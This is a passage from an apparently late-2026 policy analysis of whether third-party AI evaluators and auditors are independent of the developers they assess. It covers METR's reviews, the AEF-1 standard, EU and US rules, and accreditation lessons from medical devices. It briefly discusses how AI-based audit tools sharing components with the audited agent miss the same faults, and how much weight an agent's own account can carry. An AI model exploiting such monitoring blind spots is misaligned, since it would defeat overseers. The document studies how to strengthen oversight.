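This is serious criticism, and METR published it five days after Anthropic announced that a METR team was working in its offices. The review was done under the older terms, which gave Anthropic the right to veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions. Because Anthropic could have blocked the review, its publication is better evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism than it would be if Anthropic had no veto.

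The review is strong evidence that Anthropic does not dictate what METR concludes, but weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do with a more damaging report. Suppose a tolerant developer allows 90% of moderately critical reports to be published, and a controlling one allows 60% because a little criticism makes the evaluator look credible. A reader who initially thought the two types equally likely should be 60% confident that the developer is tolerant after seeing one such report. For a report that could have delayed a launch, the rates might be 80% and 5%, and the reader's confidence after seeing it should be 94% instead.

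METR's October review probably falls between these cases. It made Anthropic's reasoning less credible, but METR agreed with the company's overall conclusion. The review was also fairly light. METR relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so the review can't show how Anthropic would respond if an evaluator found something in its systems that the company had missed.

Two other critical findings from METR make it less likely that the October review was a rare exception. In May, METR judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR found it plausible that models from July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them had been low.

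Readers see only the reports that are published. If a developer vetoed one report in four and the evaluator had to keep quiet about it, the other three might make the evaluator look independent. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, describes a similar option for developers. Any of the four companies could have left silently, and METR would have treated it as though it had never taken part. All four stayed. METR may have needed to promise this to get them to join, and it did make progress on another point, because the companies had no right to approve the final report. But if a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing its results, nobody outside the pilot would know.

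### The value of being invited back

An evaluator that takes no fees can still lose the access it needs for future work if it offends a developer. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, on terms they have not yet settled. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while OpenAI decides how much access to give it for the next assessment.

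The pressure affects even an evaluator that cares only about safety. Suppose an evaluator hopes to do five more assessments at a developer, each with a 20% chance of revealing a serious danger that everyone else would miss. If invited back, it can expect to find one such danger. If including a disputed criticism in today's report would cut its chance of being invited back from 90% to 60%, the expected number of serious discoveries would fall by 0.3. A conscientious evaluator might well leave the criticism out. But the same reasoning would apply to every later report, and an evaluator that always followed it would never publish anything its host disliked.

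*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over an evaluation's design from control of the computing, data, funding and model access it needs, and applies this distinction to twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control those resources never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the definition, since Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as independent only if it can keep working without a provider's approval. The definition is still useful because an evaluator with full editorial control over its report on this year's model might have no way of testing next year's.

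Buck writes that Redwood does not depend much on official relationships with developers and would survive losing them. An evaluator with other research to do can be much blunter than one whose staff, donors and reputation all depend on early access to new models. This is why Gyges so strongly emphasises Anthropic's power to revoke METR's access.

### Terms that would protect the evaluator

Fixing the scope in advance stops a developer from narrowing the question once it sees where the work is heading. Medicine offers some evidence that committing in advance changes results. In a 2015 paper, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit from the treatment. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome before starting, only two did.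 Treatments may also have become harder to improve on, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

AI evaluators disagree about how tightly to define the work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator tries to confirm or refute. Cotra thinks companies' current claims are too vague for this and leave out important questions, so evaluators should investigate more like scientists. A contract could accommodate both approaches by listing the questions the evaluator must answer and reserving, say, a third of its time to pursue whatever it finds along the way. The developer then could not declare a surprising discovery out of scope.

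Publishing the contract would be better than publishing a summary. METR's June report shows why, since the informal understanding between METR and OpenAI was much less restrictive than the terms OpenAI could legally enforce. The parties could black out prices and security arrangements. Readers mainly need the clauses on access, approval, redaction and termination, and those contain few trade secrets.

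The contract can list the permitted categories of redaction and require the developer to mark each redaction with its category. The evaluator should be free to say when it disagrees. Someone other than the developer also has to settle disputes, because a developer that decides what counts as confidential can stretch even a narrow category. "Model architecture" could cover just a diagram of a new network, or any result from which a rival might guess something about the network. A referee who could read the original passage could judge a redaction much more easily than a reader who sees only the redacted report.

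Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee if that fails. This protects it if a manager wants to hide a problem from the board, but not if the board also wants to keep the problem quiet. Being able to contact a regulator covers that case, provided the non-disclosure agreement explicitly permits it. Otherwise, an evaluator that found an urgent danger would have to choose between breaking its contract and saying nothing.

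A developer could guarantee an evaluator future access by agreeing to, for example, three assessments over two years, with minimum access for each. The developer could end the agreement early only for a listed reason, such as a security breach, and an outside arbitrator would decide whether the reason was genuine. This would remove most of the pressure on the evaluator when writing the first two reports. The third would still come just before a renewal, so the parties would do better to agree the next term before the evaluator starts writing that report.

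Finally, the public should hear when an evaluator leaves. In the United States, a listed company has four business days to announce that its financial auditor has resigned or been dismissed. The company must disclose certain disagreements from the previous two years, ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether the company's account is correct, and file that letter. An auditor that loses a client over a disagreement therefore has a chance to tell investors about it, and a company that wants to replace a strict auditor has to consider what the former auditor might write.

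The American rule has a gap that AI developers could also use. A company does not have to give its reason for changing auditors if there was no disagreement of the kind the rule covers, and an auditor that wants other clients may prefer not to describe a dispute. Developers can also drop an evaluator without dismissing it, by letting a six-week pilot end and not arranging another. A notice rule for AI evaluators would therefore need to cover lapsed agreements and sharp cuts in access. It would work best with a public list that recorded each evaluation on the day it began, along with the date its report was due. If an evaluation then ended without a published report, the list would show that the report was missing, and journalists could ask both sides why.

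## What current independence standards would and would not catch

An evaluator's protections currently depend mostly on what it can negotiate. Between July 2025 and September 2026, evaluators, researchers and governments produced five texts on how outside evaluation should work across the field. All five favour independent evaluators, but they differ on what requirements those evaluators must meet and on who, if anyone, checks that they meet them.

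### What the texts require

The AI Evaluator Forum published its standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. The Forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, RAND, and Transluce, which chairs it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, the evaluator must at least be able to send the model any query it likes, and ideally should see its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power to explore, and the final say over scope, methods and how the results are presented.

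Two clauses deal directly with independence. Section 2.2 bars the developer from having "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, with specific questions on matters such as shareholdings and second jobs. The evaluator fills in the AEF-1 checklist itself, so readers have to take its answers on trust.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September, is stricter about business ties. Under its conditions, AI developers should not own, govern or have other significant business with embedded evaluators, and no payment should depend on the findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control. Developers should have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual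 property. They should not retaliate, and evaluators need funding they can expect to continue after an unflattering report.

Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator on the day the letter appeared. Accenture would fail the letter's rule on other business because it develops and sells products with Anthropic, but it could still pass AEF-1's rule against control. The letter is not binding, and it calls for someone to codify and enforce conditions like these. More than 100 people signed it at first, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the total later passed 200, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. All signed as individuals.

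Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, is also a proposal that no one enforces. It defines auditing as rigorous verification by a third party with deep access to non-public information. It describes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous auditing that would still work if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. A higher level would therefore make it harder to fool an honest auditor with doctored logs. It would do less to expose an auditor that the developer controls, because the developer has no need to deceive that auditor.

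The EU's Code of Practice is backed by a regulator, and developers of general-purpose AI models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, as the introduction to its *Safety & Security Chapter* explains, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test their most capable models for severe risks. They can skip this outside testing for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified.

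To qualify under the Code, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk and in testing models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect confidential information. These criteria would exclude an incompetent evaluator, but only the requirement that the evaluator be "independent" could exclude a skilled one that takes orders from the developer. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on what qualifications and independence evaluators should have. The Office can demand documents from developers and fine those that break the Act, but it does not supervise the evaluators they hire.

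In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, developers including Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules. But the question is fair, because a promise to hire independent auditors means little if the developer decides who counts as independent.

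### Grading independence

Professional rules usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three separate scales. They designed the scheme for audits of AI agents, including audits in which other AI agents do some of the work.

One scale scores auditors by who controls them. A developer that reviews itself gets 0, and a second team under the same management gets 1. A separate organisation that the developer pays gets 2, the score Ghanem and Al-Bander give most outside audits of algorithms today. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the developer appoints and pays it, and it has access rights it can enforce.

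Another scale scores evidence. The AI agent's own account of what it did gets 0. Logs that the developer controls get 1, because the agent may be unable to alter them but the developer can. Records get 2 if outsiders could detect any later tampering, and 3 if secure hardware or cryptography also prevents the developer from creating false ones.

The remaining scale measures how far the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit, such as the same underlying model. Shared components matter because both systems may then miss the same problem. Let each miss a fraction *p* of faults, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a given fault is

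*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If the developer's tool and the auditor's tool each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%. With a perfect correlation, both miss the same 20%, so the auditor's tool catches nothing the developer's tool missed.

Adding more tools of the same kind doesn't help much. If every pair of *n* auditors has correlation *ρ*, together they are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, nine auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number is equivalent to more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges. This matters in practice for evaluators that receive free use of a developer's models, since the cheapest tool for reading that developer's logs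 may be the model that generated them.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement and ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. But it relied mainly on background information about AI trends and on information from Anthropic about its models, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Because Anthropic controlled so much of the evidence, the assessment would probably get an overall grade of 1, even if METR got a perfect grade for independence from Anthropic. METR called the assessment preliminary and listed its sources, so a reader could work out this grade.

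To estimate how much the grades matter, Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled a company's internal audit of an AI agent, using a human team, a second agent built on the same family of models, and the provider's logs. The audit found 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have seen. That figure depends on the assumptions that 90% of the second agent's misses came from what it shared with the first, and that the internal team would report a problem 60% of the time. Other inputs would change the total, but the audit would still find nothing in half of the fault categories.

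Evidence can also earn a good grade and still be incomplete. For example, a log can be genuine and tamper-proof but cover only the developer's best month. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include a statement of what it was drawn from, what it leaves out and why, and whether the recording finished.

Their scheme is good at exposing weak audits that are described honestly. It is less good at exposing an auditor that is independent only in name, because that is a form of collusion with the developer that the grades leave out, and they assume no such collusion occurs.

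### One evaluator, clause by clause

In a new version of the Larchmere story, the founder left the developer six months before she set up the firm. The developer gives money to a foundation, which gives Larchmere £2 million a year, its only income. The developer is also Larchmere's only client. A manager at the developer drafts the findings, and the founder signs them.

The table applies AEF-1, the open letter and the EU Code's list of qualifications to these facts.

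| Fact about Larchmere | AEF-1 | Open letter | EU Code's qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder recently left the developer | Disclose if it is a potential conflict | Disclose and mitigate | Not mentioned |
| Foundation passes on the developer's money | Banned if it gives the developer control, otherwise disclose | Banned if it depends on the findings, otherwise disclose and mitigate | Not mentioned |
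| Developer is the only client | Disclose if it is a potential conflict | Not banned, but funding should survive a harsh report | Not mentioned |
| Developer drafts the findings | Banned | Banned | Not mentioned |

The founder can truthfully answer no to AEF-1's question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", because she left her old job six months ago. Her answer doesn't reveal that job to readers. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts should still cover it, but she decides whether it does.

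The foundation makes section 2.2 difficult to apply. If the developer can have the grant stopped at any time, it has financial control over Larchmere, even though the money comes through the foundation. Larchmere could reply that the foundation has its own trustees and has never threatened to stop paying. It could also name the foundation in its report without naming the foundation's donors, and most readers would assume the grant was ordinary charity.

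Larchmere has only one client, but it passes the letter's rule against "other significant commercial business" with a developer because it has no other business. It would close within months if it lost that client's fees. Accenture would fail the rule, even though losing Anthropic's evaluation fees would barely affect it. The rule works well against large firms with something else to sell. For small firms, the condition on funding is more useful, but the letter does not specify who would provide the money.

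Letting the developer draft the findings violates both of the Forum's texts outright. It is what makes Larchmere a front, and it is also the fact readers are least likely to discover, because Larchmere's checklist will state that it controlled its own analysis and wrote its own report. A journalist could find the founder's old job on her online profile and perhaps trace the grant through the foundation's accounts, but the drafts are on two private computer systems.

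Grading Larchmere by Ghanem and Al-Bander's rules has the same problem. From the outside it looks like a separate organisation working for the developer, which gets a 2 for control, but in practice it works like another team under the developer's management, which gets a 1. The accord would exclude Larchmere only if someone other than the developer investigated who runs it.

### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

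Bak-Coleman published his criticisms of AEF-1 on 3 December 2026. In his example, the evaluator who gives shares to his sister has other conflicts of interest. A charity backed by an investor in the developer funds him, the developer offers him a job during the evaluation, and he worries that he would lose future work if his report were harsh. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

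The employment question is too narrow. The general duty to disclose can partly make up for this, as when METR reported its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic although no specific question covered them. A less scrupulous evaluator could have kept quiet. Adding "in the past four years, or in talks about a job" to the question would fix most of the problem.

His point about competitors also holds. Section 2.2 forbids control by the developer under evaluation but not by its rivals, whose shareholdings only have to be disclosed. The omission is odd because the employment question covers direct competitors, so the drafters knew rivals could matter. The Forum has since closed part of the gap for embedded evaluators by objecting in its letter to ownership or governance by AI developers in general. But "owned" could mean a majority of the shares or any shares at all, and whether Goodfire, in which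 Anthropic invested, would meet the condition depends on which is meant.

AEF-1's questions about family shareholdings cover only partners and dependants. The Forum could easily extend them to siblings, like the one in Bak-Coleman's example. Friends and former colleagues are harder to cover, because the field is so small that nearly every evaluator would have to declare some, and readers would struggle to tell which relationships mattered.

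Future access raises a similar difficulty. Every evaluator would like its host to invite it back, so asking whether it does would always get the same answer. It would be more useful to ask whether the parties had already agreed on the next evaluation when the evaluator wrote its report. AEF-1 also applies to one evaluation at a time, so it is poorly suited to detecting pressure that builds up over several.

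METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, one of the first to use AEF-1, shows how much a frank evaluator can voluntarily disclose. METR said it had tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety. It also said it had flagged redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

Bak-Coleman's remaining complaint is that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may not know what its donors own, especially if the money comes through a fund, but it could ask them and publish their answers or refusals. That would have exposed Larchmere's foundation if the foundation had answered honestly.

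Some of his broader criticisms are weaker. He contrasts AEF-1's 19 pages with the single page on conflicts of interest that medical journal editors use, but AEF-1 also covers access, methods and reporting. A more damaging criticism is that AEF-1's 39 references, by his account, include almost nothing from the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields, which long ago closed the gap over recent jobs. He also calls these evaluations "clearly captured", but while his examples establish conflicts of interest and, in METR's case, some deference to the companies, none shows a developer deciding a conclusion.

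The Forum does not seem to have replied publicly to the second post, which was only two days old on 5 December.

### The case for a minimum that evaluators already use

The best argument for AEF-1 is that evaluators could adopt it without waiting for a law. SecureBio, which helped write it, has described how it applies each part. It accepts money from some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and refuses it from others, and it discloses which in every public report. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects the conclusions. It also tells them when its access to the model was inadequate.

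SecureBio has added rules of its own. It keeps one set of test questions private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on its other tests. A model that does much worse on the private questions may have seen the others in training. Where it can, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that readers can check how the developer has summarised SecureBio's findings.

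A shared standard also gives evaluators some bargaining power. A developer could go to a less demanding evaluator if only SecureBio insisted on writing its own conclusions. If all twelve members of the Forum insist, the developer has to accept the condition, do without the Forum's members, or explain publicly why it is using someone else. A much stricter standard might fail in these negotiations, because evaluators that need a developer's permission to work can't refuse its terms for long.

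Even unchecked answers have some value. "The developer did not control our analysis" is a statement of fact, whereas "we are independent" is too vague to be false. If Larchmere's drafts leaked, its founder couldn't claim to have misunderstood the question. Customers who had relied on the report might also have a legal claim that they wouldn't have if the firm had merely called itself independent. The argument is weaker if exposure is unlikely or if Larchmere has no assets worth suing for.

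Evaluators also wrote these rules for themselves. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio all helped write AEF-1. People who do the work know which conditions are realistic, and their involvement probably helps to explain why their organisations adopted the standard so quickly. It may also explain why the standard is lenient towards former developer staff, since many evaluators used to work for developers. Adan and colleagues raise a different limitation, which is that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator has enough access to carry out an assessment, and many evaluators never get it.

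### What a disclosure cannot prove

A disclosure checklist works best when a dependent auditor wants to be honest, because it reminds the auditor of ties it might have overlooked and lets readers discount its findings accordingly. A front, meaning an auditor that is independent only in name, has no reason to answer truthfully, so a form that declares no conflicts can be a slightly bad sign. Suppose 50 of 1,000 auditors are fronts, and all 50 declare no conflicts. If 60% of the 950 honest auditors have none to declare, 570 of them submit the same form. Fronts then make up about 8% of the auditors declaring no conflicts, compared with 5% of all auditors. A shrewder front would declare something minor, such as an adviser who once worked for the developer.

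Better questions would help with recent jobs, siblings and donors, because an outsider can often check the answers against public records. They would not help much with control, because usually the only people who know who decided a conclusion are the ones filling in the form. Someone else would have to see the messages, successive drafts and evaluator's notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions escrow, in which a neutral party holds an evaluator's notes, as one way to handle sensitive material, and warns that a developer with too much control over those notes could undermine the assessment. Escrowed notes would also give an accreditor or licensing authority evidence of who decided what, if it later had the right to read them.

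METR's note on Claude Mythos 5.1 honestly discloses how its summary was produced, but not what changed between drafts. METR wrote the initial summary, Anthropic then had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. Readers can't tell from this whether Anthropic corrected a date or softened a conclusion. METR could settle the question by publishing its initial draft next to the final one, with confidential details blacked out in both.

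## How accreditation could expose a front

An accreditor can see evidence that never appears on an auditor's disclosure form, because it visits the auditor's office, reads its files and watches its staff at work. *Building trust* (2025), from Australia's companies regulator, ASIC, shows why such checks are needed. ASIC asked financial auditors to report any breaches of the independence rules, then examined 48 auditors whose records suggested a higher risk. It found likely breaches by 15 of them, including five with client relationships that the law explicitly bans. None of the 15 had reported a breach before ASIC started asking questions. Because ASIC picked risky cases, breaches are probably much rarer among Australian auditors as a whole, but that doesn't explain why none of these 15 had reported one.

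### The chain from accreditor to company

In January 2025 Anthropic announced that the audit firm Schellman had certified the company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records the company uses to manage risks from AI. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American accreditor, had checked Schellman and approved it to issue such certificates.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes what a company's AI management system should contain. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets rules for firms that certify any kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifying AI management systems, such as what the auditors must know about AI. ISO/IEC 17011 covers the bodies that accredit those firms, which also review one another across borders. None of this tests whether a particular model is safe, though a customer who sees the certificate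 might assume it does.

A front would have some difficulty meeting ISO/IEC 17021-1. A certifier must look for threats to its impartiality from its owners, finances, contracts and staff, and it can't sell advice on the systems it certifies. Someone who took no part in the audit must make the final decision, and the certifier can't outsource that decision. Larchmere would break the rule against outsourcing if a manager at the developer decided the result.

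To check compliance, the accreditor reads the certifier's procedures, interviews staff, samples files from past audits and watches an audit at a client's premises. It has to return at least every two years. But accreditors usually arrange these visits in advance, and a front can do an honest audit while someone is watching. And if a certifier took orders on five of its last 100 jobs, an accreditor that read ten of the 100 files at random would miss all five about 58% of the time.

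The company pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditor. In the EU, each country has a single national accreditor, which can't make a profit or compete with its counterparts. The United States has several, so a certifier that finds one too strict can try another.

The EU's AI Act has a similar chain. A national authority assesses an auditor and notifies the European Commission that it is qualified, which makes the auditor a "notified body". A notified body must be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It also needs enough expertise of its own to judge any work it hands to others. The Act's rule on competitors is stricter than the one in AEF-1, which only requires evaluators to disclose a rival's shareholding.

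However, a developer can usually choose its own notified body, and the Act lets developers of most high-risk systems assess themselves. These rules also don't cover general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT.

### The breast implants and the fake hip

The EU has used notified bodies for medical devices since the 1990s. One of them, the German company TÜV Rheinland, approved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). (TÜV Rheinland is a separate company from TÜV SÜD, which certified the Brumadinho dam.) PIP had approval to use medical-grade silicone gel but filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel.

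According to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before visits. The French regulator found the gel in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants.

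TÜV Rheinland says PIP deceived it too, and nothing suggests PIP controlled it. A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud. The European Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but must investigate once it has evidence of a problem. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Comparing PIP's purchases of medical-grade gel with its sales of implants could have exposed the fraud.

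An accreditor could make the same mistake when it inspects an auditor. If it gives Larchmere two weeks' notice and reads only the files Larchmere offers, Larchmere can hide the developer's messages as easily as PIP hid its gel.

In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested notified bodies in several countries by posing as representatives of an invented Chinese manufacturer of an artificial hip. They modelled the invented hip on a metal one that its maker had recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed it replaced. A Slovak body that reviewed the design was willing to approve it.

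PIP had hidden the evidence from TÜV Rheinland, but the problem with the hip was in the paperwork the reviewers already had, so surprise visits would not have helped. The journalists' test shows that a false application can reveal conduct that a certifier would never admit to its accreditor, though it can't show how common such leniency was.

### What the EU changed

In 2013 the EU told notified bodies to make surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every three years. Experts from the Commission and other member states also began joining national authorities' inspections of notified bodies. A new Medical Device Regulation, which applied from May 2021, made every notified body reapply. It requires surprise visits at least once every five years and tests of sample devices.

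These changes probably removed many of the weakest bodies. About 80 existed in 2012, and only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation when it took effect. But manufacturers then had trouble finding a body with time to review their devices, and in 2023 the EU gave them until 2027 or 2028 to get many older devices approved again. There is little evidence on whether implants have become safer. The reforms improved supervision, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, which gives those bodies a reason to be lenient.

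### Who may own a test laboratory

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has written a more precise test of control. Phones, routers and many other devices need approval under its rules before they go on sale, and private laboratories do the testing. Until 2024, one of the laboratories it recognised belonged to Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer whose equipment the FCC considers a threat to national security.

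In May 2025 the FCC adopted rules against laboratories owned, controlled or directed by certain organisations, including companies the US government has linked to China's military. The rules also cover the bodies that certify equipment and those that accredit laboratories. A direct or indirect stake of 10% by such an organisation is enough to disqualify a laboratory. Laboratories must also declare every owner with at least 5%, so the FCC can see stakes that fall just below the limit. That September, it began withdrawing recognition from seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled.

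An AI version could list the leading developers and their parent companies instead. If a developer held 24% of Larchmere through an investment company, its stake would be just under the usual threshold for ownership registers but well over the FCC's limit. If it held 8% and a veto over the budget, Larchmere would have to declare the stake, and an inspector could then ask what rights came with it.

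The FCC's rules can still miss a nominee shareholder or a secret contract, because laboratories supply much of the information themselves. When the FCC adopted the rules, it also proposed excluding all laboratories in "foreign adversary" countries, whoever owned them. A laboratory's location is easier to check than who controls it, but it is a poor substitute. The FCC estimates that laboratories in China test about three quarters of American electronics, so the wider ban would exclude many laboratories that no listed organisation controls.

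### Licensing private verifiers

Several proposals would create an accreditation system for AI auditors. The government would license private "independent verification organisations", and developers would either have to hire one or gain some legal protection by doing so. Weil traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's work on "regulatory markets" and to Dean Ball's "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. He reports that a California bill along these lines failed in 2026 and that Virginia is studying the idea. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five approved verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

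Supporters think private verifiers can keep up with AI better than a government agency can. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) calls them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Fathom argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods, and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate in practice.

#### The June draft and the July bill

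In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* describes it as a dramatic expansion of the audits in Illinois's SB 315. The draft would have large developers hire a licensed verifier for audits every six months. An applicant for a licence would have to demonstrate "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry" and report where its money came from. It would lose the licence if a later change compromised that independence.

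The draft requires independence from the industry but doesn't define it. Read strictly, the requirement could exclude every verifier, since AI developers would be paying them. The office issuing licences would have to decide which payments were acceptable. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a different complaint, from the industry, about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

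Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in committee. Under the bill, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety framework, but the auditor would not need a licence. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

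| | June draft, licensed verifier | July bill, licensed verifier | July bill, yearly auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires it | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Ownership ties | Must show independence from the AI industry | Must show independence from the AI industry | No financial interest in either direction |
| Payment | Must report funding sources | Must report funding sources | Cannot depend on the results |
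| Who receives the report | Government | Government and developer at the same time | Developer, which publishes a redacted copy |
| Can the government order a repeat? | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

The clearest rules on ownership and pay apply to the auditors who don't need a licence, while the rules for licensed verifiers depend on regulations that the government would write later. The bill also doesn't define "financial interest". The term would presumably cover Anthropic's investment in Goodfire if Goodfire became Anthropic's yearly auditor, but might not cover the products that Accenture and Anthropic sell together.

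Sending the report to the government and the developer at the same time prevents the developer from quietly rejecting a finished report and asking for another, but it doesn't stop a verifier from showing the developer an earlier draft. If a repeat audit is ordered, the June draft would have the developer "obtain" it, apparently from any verifier it chooses, including the one that did the original. The July bill also lets the government order a licensed verifier to produce a report, but it doesn't require a different verifier.

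A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. The July bill makes an exception if the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give a dependent verifier a good reason to report problems in writing. The incentive would be weaker for a front, which might have nothing to lose but the licence.

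Both texts protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims would have to show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and they couldn't demand the verifier's documents until it had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. Some protection may be necessary, since no small evaluator could pay for a disaster, but lawsuits are one of the few ways for outsiders to obtain an auditor's drafts and messages. Without lawsuits, government inspectors would need to read those drafts routinely.

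#### The position in December 2026

None of the federal proposals has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main ones on 4 December. Trahan's newly revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act both rely on private verifiers. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. A developer would then have no private firm to control, though it could still try to influence the agency. Most of that bill's measures would not start for 18 months.

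Developers will be hiring auditors much sooner. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to do so by 31 December. Desai pointed out in November that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The companies will therefore sign contracts before anyone has the job of checking the auditors.

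### An inspection designed to find control

Existing accreditation mostly checks whether an auditor is competent and follows its own procedures. To find a front, inspectors would need to investigate who actually makes the auditor's decisions, much as courts and fund regulators do when they check whether a company operates the way its documents say it does.

Inspectors could start with ownership and money. ASIC chose its 48 auditors by combining its own data on about 2,900 auditors with public information about their clients, looking for long relationships, other paid work and personal ties. An AI licensing office could compare each auditor's owners, directors, lenders, donors and former employers with those of the developers. It should then read a year of bank statements and payroll records. If Larchmere's only income came from a foundation, the inspectors would ask the foundation who had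 funded it, and would refuse Larchmere a licence if the foundation wouldn't answer.

Next, the inspectors, not the auditor, should choose which audits to examine. A random sample may miss the one audit in which the auditor took orders from the developer, so the inspectors should include the audits where a bad result would have hurt the developer most, such as one done just before a major launch.

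The inspectors would interview the people who ran the tests one at a time, with no managers or lawyers from the developer present. A tester could explain who wrote the test plan, which attempts the team dropped and what result would have disproved the developer's claim. The inspectors would then show her the published report and ask what had changed since she last saw it. This matters most for a well-staffed front, where honest testers may not know that the director altered their conclusions. If Larchmere's testers all remember 85 catches and the report has 93, the director would have to explain the difference.

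The contracts and drafts should show where the change came from. Inspectors need the original files with their editing history, because an exported copy can leave out who wrote each sentence. A conclusion written before the tests, as in Delve's leaked drafts, would be strong evidence that the auditor hadn't based it on the results. A message from the developer telling Larchmere to count late alarms as catches would also mean a great deal if nobody at Larchmere had argued for doing so, while a comment correcting a date would mean little.

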